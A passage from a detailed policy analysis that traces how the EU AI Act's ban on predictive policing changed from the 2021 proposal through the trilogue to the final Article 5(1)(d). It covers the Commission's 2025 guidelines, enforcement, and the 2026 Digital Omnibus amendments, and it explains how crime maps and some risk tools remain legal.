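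As before, the ban also covered systems that relied on "profiling of a natural person" or on the past criminal behaviour of individuals or groups.

The words "or groups thereof" closed a possible loophole in the draft for scores given to a whole gang. In *Groups of Persons in the Proposed AI Act Amendments*, Nikiforov considers the recognition of groups across Parliament's text a major novelty, because this field of law had protected individuals. He also points out that MEPs never defined a group. A gang is clearly a group, but it is much less clear whether the residents of a street are. If they are, a map that marks their street as dangerous might count as a risk assessment of them.

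When Fair Trials quoted the clause after both votes, it left out the words "or administrative", which could have extended the ban to software that looks for likely benefit or tax fraud. Recital 26a, an explanatory paragraph that MEPs added to the preamble, mentions fraud prediction, but only in systems used by or for law enforcement authorities. A welfare office with its own fraud scores could have cited the recital to argue that the ban did not cover it, and a claimant could have replied that the ban itself has no such limit.

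The clause treats "the person's location" as one of that person's characteristics. It would stop police from rating a man as dangerous because of where he lives, but would not obviously stop them from rating his street. The phrase still resembles an answer to the campaigners' demand on places, and Parliament came close to presenting it as one. Its summary in *Artificial intelligence act* describes a ban on predictive policing "based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour", and SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) repeats the description.

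SKALA, the German burglary system, would probably have stayed legal. Parliament defined profiling as the processing of personal data, and neighbourhood statistics like those SKALA uses are not normally personal data. The Crime Anticipation System was at greater risk than under the rapporteurs' draft, because its input on the nearest known offender uses that person's location as well as past crimes. But Dutch police could have removed this input and kept the map.

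A ban on the Dutch system would also have depended on whether the text prohibited predicting an offence as a separate practice, which the grammar again leaves unclear. Recital 26a supports the broader reading because it lists "predictions, profiles or risk assessments" as alternatives, but it too ties these predictions to data about people. Fair Trials, EDRi and their partners had used exactly the quoted words in their statement of November 2021. This is firmer evidence of their influence than anything in Amendment 76, whose wording came from the Commission.

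MEPs could easily have written a clause that plainly covered places, using wording similar to Oakland's municipal code. The code defines predictive policing technology as algorithms that forecast "places or times that have a high risk of crime", as well as people likely to be connected to a crime. It exempts software that only maps past crimes.

In February, Ferris called for a ban on prediction "against people and places". In Fair Trials' *EU Parliament approves landmark AI law*, published the day after the plenary vote, he called the outcome "a historic result" and did not mention that most crime maps would probably remain legal.

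## The trilogue, the final law and its effect (July 2023 to December 2026)

The Council had adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, six months before Parliament voted, and it contained no ban on crime prediction. Governments kept risk assessments of individuals on the high-risk list, where the Commission had put them, but left "crime analytics" off the list, as they had in November 2021.

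Their reasons are hard to document because Council working groups negotiate in private. One indication is the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), a note the French presidency sent to the other governments that April. It lists the parts of the bill that affect the police, and the only banned practice it includes is live biometric identification. France justified its changes by citing the special features of police work, the need for flexibility in emergencies and the confidentiality of police information. These arguments support looser rules for the police in general but don't explain why officers should be able to score people whom nobody suspects of a crime.

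### The negotiations

In July 2023 Fair Trials helped draft Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues*, a joint statement with 150 entries in its list of signatories. It also signed Amnesty International's *EU policymakers*, a 19 September statement on police technology. Both called for a ban on "all forms of predictive and profiling systems" in law enforcement and criminal justice, including those aimed at locations. The September statement cites Parliament's point (da) next to this demand, but point (da) did not clearly cover locations. The campaigners were therefore asking for more than Parliament had adopted, while its negotiators were already struggling to keep what it had adopted.

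The groups also opposed exceptions that the Council wanted for the police. These included an exclusion for national security, an exemption from registering high-risk systems in a public database, and weaker human oversight. Even if the ban survived, these exceptions would determine which rules applied to systems it did not cover.

On 8 December, with the final session under way, Fair Trials signed Amnesty International's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023) along with 69 other groups and 34 individuals. The letter accused governments of pushing to allow "most forms of predictive policing". The word "most" suggests that governments had by then accepted a ban on some forms. Fair Trials' *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction systems* supports this, saying that an early Council compromise contained a prohibition, but one too vague to stop any of the discriminatory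 systems then in use in Europe. Fair Trials did not quote the compromise, so its claim is hard to check.

Negotiators reached a deal that day after more than 36 hours of talks. EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023) called the result a partial prohibition that left out "the majority of predictive policing systems". Griff Ferris of Fair Trials called it "a small victory" and said the EU had missed an opportunity to ban these systems fully. Fair Trials objected most to the omission from the ban of place-based systems, which it said police used widely across Europe.

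Both organisations were reacting to a summary, because the text was not yet public. Fair Trials wrote, for example, that police would not have to publish details of their high-risk systems. The final Act requires police to register them, but in a section of the database that the public cannot see.

### What Article 5(1)(d) forbids

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(d) forbids selling or using an AI system for "making risk assessments of natural persons" to predict how likely they are to commit a criminal offence, if the assessment is "based solely on" profiling them or judging their "personality traits and characteristics".

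The final clause omits much of Parliament's point (da). It does not mention groups, administrative offences or a person's location. It also drops the reference to predicting "the occurrence or reoccurrence" of an offence, which might have made prediction a separate banned practice. Past criminal behaviour is no longer on the list of forbidden grounds for an assessment.

The most important addition is the word "solely", and its meaning is not obvious. The Act takes its definition of profiling from data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as behaviour. This covers any kind of personal data, so a program that predicts a man's behaviour from his convictions is profiling him. On a literal reading, nearly every automated score of a person rests solely on profiling, so the ban would be very wide.

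The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret the ban more narrowly. An assessment can fall outside the ban if it also uses other elements, in particular objective and verifiable facts established beforehand. To prevent evasion, those elements must be "real, substantial and meaningful". A police force could not avoid the ban by adding one token variable to a score based on age and address, but it might do so by adding arrest records. Fair Trials had originally objected to police data because an arrest record proves only that police arrested someone.

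The clause also exempts AI that supports a human assessment of whether a person is involved in a crime, provided that people have already grounded that assessment in "objective and verifiable facts" with a direct link to a crime. In one of the Commission's examples, police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they discussed buying weapons in dark web chat groups. Officers may then use AI to investigate that suspicion by combining crime maps with number-plate records of the suspects' cars.

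In another of the guidelines' examples, a judge deciding whether to detain an accused person before trial may use a risk tool trained on the criminal histories of people in similar cases, along with factors such as age group, income and employment status. There is a factual basis for the accusation, but the tool still forecasts the accused person's behaviour from that of similar people. Fair Trials had wanted to ban such forecasts in court as well as in policing.

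The exception also depends on how carefully a person reviews the software's results. The Commission refers to the EU Court of Justice's 2022 judgment in *Ligue des droits humains*, on the screening of air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. The court required a person to review each match individually, using objective criteria. If courts apply that standard here, an officer who approves a score without reviewing it will not satisfy the exception.

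The Act does not cover national security. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a system the ban would otherwise cover may be legal if its users employ it exclusively for national security. If a company sells a system for both security and policing, the Act applies. The exemption therefore depends on the word "exclusively", which was still in square brackets in the French presidency's draft of April 2022, as a point for further discussion. The guidelines do not explain where policing ends and national security begins, and the distinction is hardest to make for terrorism. The Commission would ban a police system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status, but an intelligence service could use the same system.

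### Four texts compared

The table below applies each version of the law to three AI systems that police might use. The list names likely offenders based on their arrests and convictions. The score uses only personal traits such as age, address and debts. The map uses only the times and places of past burglaries. "Settled" means the wording gives a clear answer, and "interpretation" means a lawyer could reasonably argue the opposite.

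| | List of likely offenders | Score built on personal traits | Crime map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Legal, with high-risk duties (settled) | Legal, with high-risk duties (settled) | Legal, without high-risk duties (interpretation) |
| Amendment 76, April 2022 | Illegal (settled) | Illegal (settled) | Legal (interpretation) |
| Parliament's point (da), June 2023 | Illegal (settled) | Illegal (settled) | Probably legal (interpretation) |
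| Final law, Article 5(1)(d) | Probably legal, with high-risk duties (interpretation) | Illegal (settled) | Legal (settled) |

The final law differs most from Parliament's text in how it treats past criminal behaviour. Under Amendment 76 and point (da), an assessment was illegal if it relied on such behaviour, whereas under Article 5(1)(d) the same information may help to make it legal. The Commission's guidelines support this reading. They give the example of a customs tool that takes account of an importer's criminal record for drug trafficking, and the Commission considers that this tool does not rely solely on profiling.

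Recital 42, which explains the ban, supports a good argument on the other side. It refers to a reasonable suspicion based on objective facts, and an old robbery conviction does not make someone a suspect in a new robbery. But the Commission treats reasonable suspicion as only the main example of a permitted case. Amsterdam's Top 600 might escape the ban anyway, because it is largely clerical and so may not count as an AI system.

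It is also unclear whether the ban covers Delia, the Milan system. Police could argue that it rests on facts about a criminal activity, because it works from crimes that have already happened. If it scores no identifiable person, the ban may not apply in the first place.

### How the Commission applies the ban

The Commission published its guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. They are not binding, and *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Until it does, police forces and software companies have little other guidance.

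The European Commission's examples of systems likely to be illegal include one that rates children's risk of "future violent and property offending" from their relationships with other people, including siblings, friends and parents. The Commission does not name the system, but the inputs and the police follow-up closely match Fair Trials' account of ProKid. Dutch police could still defend ProKid because it also uses the child's own contacts with the police as a suspect, which they could present as objective facts. The Commission's example does not include such contacts.

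The guidelines make clear that a system that scores parts of a city for burglary or knife crime, so that police can decide where to patrol, falls outside the ban because it does not assess a specific individual. That changes if the system then uses the area's score to profile someone who lives there. SKALA therefore remains legal. The Dutch Crime Anticipation System very probably does too, because it forecasts crime by area, even though one of its inputs concerns known offenders.

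The loss of Parliament's wording on groups has a limited effect. If police build a profile of a typical gangster from past cases and apply it to a particular man, the Commission counts this as profiling him. Only a system that rated the gang as a whole, and never applied that rating to its members, would clearly fall outside the ban.

Dropping administrative offences has a more practical effect. An authority may use AI to predict petty traffic offences or irregularities in tax payments without breaching Article 5(1)(d). Yet a tax authority that searched for likely tax criminals using dual nationality, place of birth and number of children would normally break the law. Whether the ban covers a welfare office's own fraud scores will depend largely on whether the office is looking for crimes or administrative errors.

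In 2021, Fair Trials doubted whether the EU directive on the presumption of innocence covers people with risk scores. In its guidelines, the Commission notes that Article 5(1)(d) applies earlier than the directive, when police are still making predictions and have not opened an investigation. Within its limits, the ban therefore protects people whom the directive does not.

Police systems that qualify for the exception count as high-risk. The people who oversee them must have the training and authority to question a score, and must be able to stop using the system if it does not work as intended. The relevant entry in Annex III concerns assessments of people, so a map that uses no data about them is subject to neither the ban nor the high-risk duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's claim that any system that fails to meet all the conditions of the ban will be high-risk is therefore too broad.

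OxRec shows why those duties matter. The Dutch probation service used the tool about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending, and the Commission cites it in a footnote to a passage on the opportunities crime prediction offers the authorities. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation later found that OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data, breached privacy law and created a risk of discrimination. The Dutch justice ministry told the probation service to fix the tool or stop using it. Article 5(1)(d) would probably not have banned the tool, because probation officers deal with people whose offences are already on record.

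### Enforcement and the 2026 changes

Companies that breach Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover (Pingen, 2025). The threat is weaker for police forces, because the Act lets each member state decide to what extent its public authorities can be fined.

The Future of Privacy Forum dates enforcement of the bans from August 2025, when the Act's provisions on penalties began to apply. But the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the enforcement rules, and in May 2026 member states were still choosing the authorities that would apply them. The Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under Article 5 in the first year of the bans, and no case about crime prediction appears to have become public since then. With so little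 time and so few working regulators, the lack of known cases provides almost no evidence about whether police are complying.

In June 2025, after the ban had begun, Statewatch reported that authorities in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain were still using predictive policing systems. This does not by itself show that anyone broke the law, because many such systems fall outside Article 5(1)(d). Statewatch's director, Chris Jones, complained in *EU’s secretive security AI plans need critical democratic scrutiny, says new report* that loopholes for police and immigration agencies will make it hard for people to find out when AI is being used against them. Without that knowledge, they can hardly bring the cases that would test the ban.

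Statewatch also warned that EU plans to train AI tools on the vast data held by Europol, the EU police agency, could reproduce the bias in police records. Fair Trials had raised a related concern in *MEPs give Europol free rein to use and develop AI* in 2021, when the LIBE committee backed wider powers for the agency. The ban on individual predictions applies to EU agencies as well as national police, but Europol can build many other tools without breaching it.

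The May 2026 report was the European Commission's first review of the list of banned practices. Most of the member states at a meeting in May 2025 saw no need to change the list, and nine confirmed this in writing. This is weak evidence that they were satisfied with the crime prediction ban, because the bans had taken effect only three months earlier and governments said they had too little experience to judge them. The Commission also received 547 responses to a public consultation, of which slightly more than 10 per cent proposed further bans. Crime prediction was not among the subjects the Commission marked for further monitoring.

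A ban on crime maps is unlikely to return to the agenda soon because of the Commission's test for adding bans. The test covers "new or emerging" practices that violate EU values or fundamental rights and that other EU laws do not adequately address. Police have used crime maps for years, and lawmakers knew about them when they wrote Article 5. Campaigners would need either new evidence of harm or a change of political majority.

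Lawmakers amended Article 5 in July 2026 but left its wording on crime prediction unchanged. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

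However, the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a police force that avoids the ban because a human makes the assessment does not have to meet the Act's standards for human oversight. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes, although the original Act required those used by public authorities to comply by August 2030.

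The delay also affects tools other than risk scores. Pfeffer (2026) writes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that the automated data analysis tools now spreading through German policing regularly count as high-risk. The German federal and state governments are writing their own rules for these tools, and the constitutional limits on their use are still largely unclear. For now, such national law restrains the police more than the AI Act does.

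The Omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations that use AI used to have to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding. *AI Omnibus*, an analysis by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), warns that operators may lack the skill or confidence to challenge a system's output, and gives predictive policing as an example. This concern is serious because the exception in Article 5(1)(d) relies on a human who can make an independent assessment.

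Another change may ease the shortage of data on race that Fair Trials had described as an obstacle to testing for bias. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. The European Union has now extended this permission to organisations that use AI, and to systems that are not high-risk, if the processing is strictly necessary and other safeguards apply. ECNL objects that this conflicts with the principle of collecting as little personal data as possible. A police force could now use such data to check whether its crime map leads it to send patrols disproportionately to minority neighbourhoods, but the new permission does not require it to.
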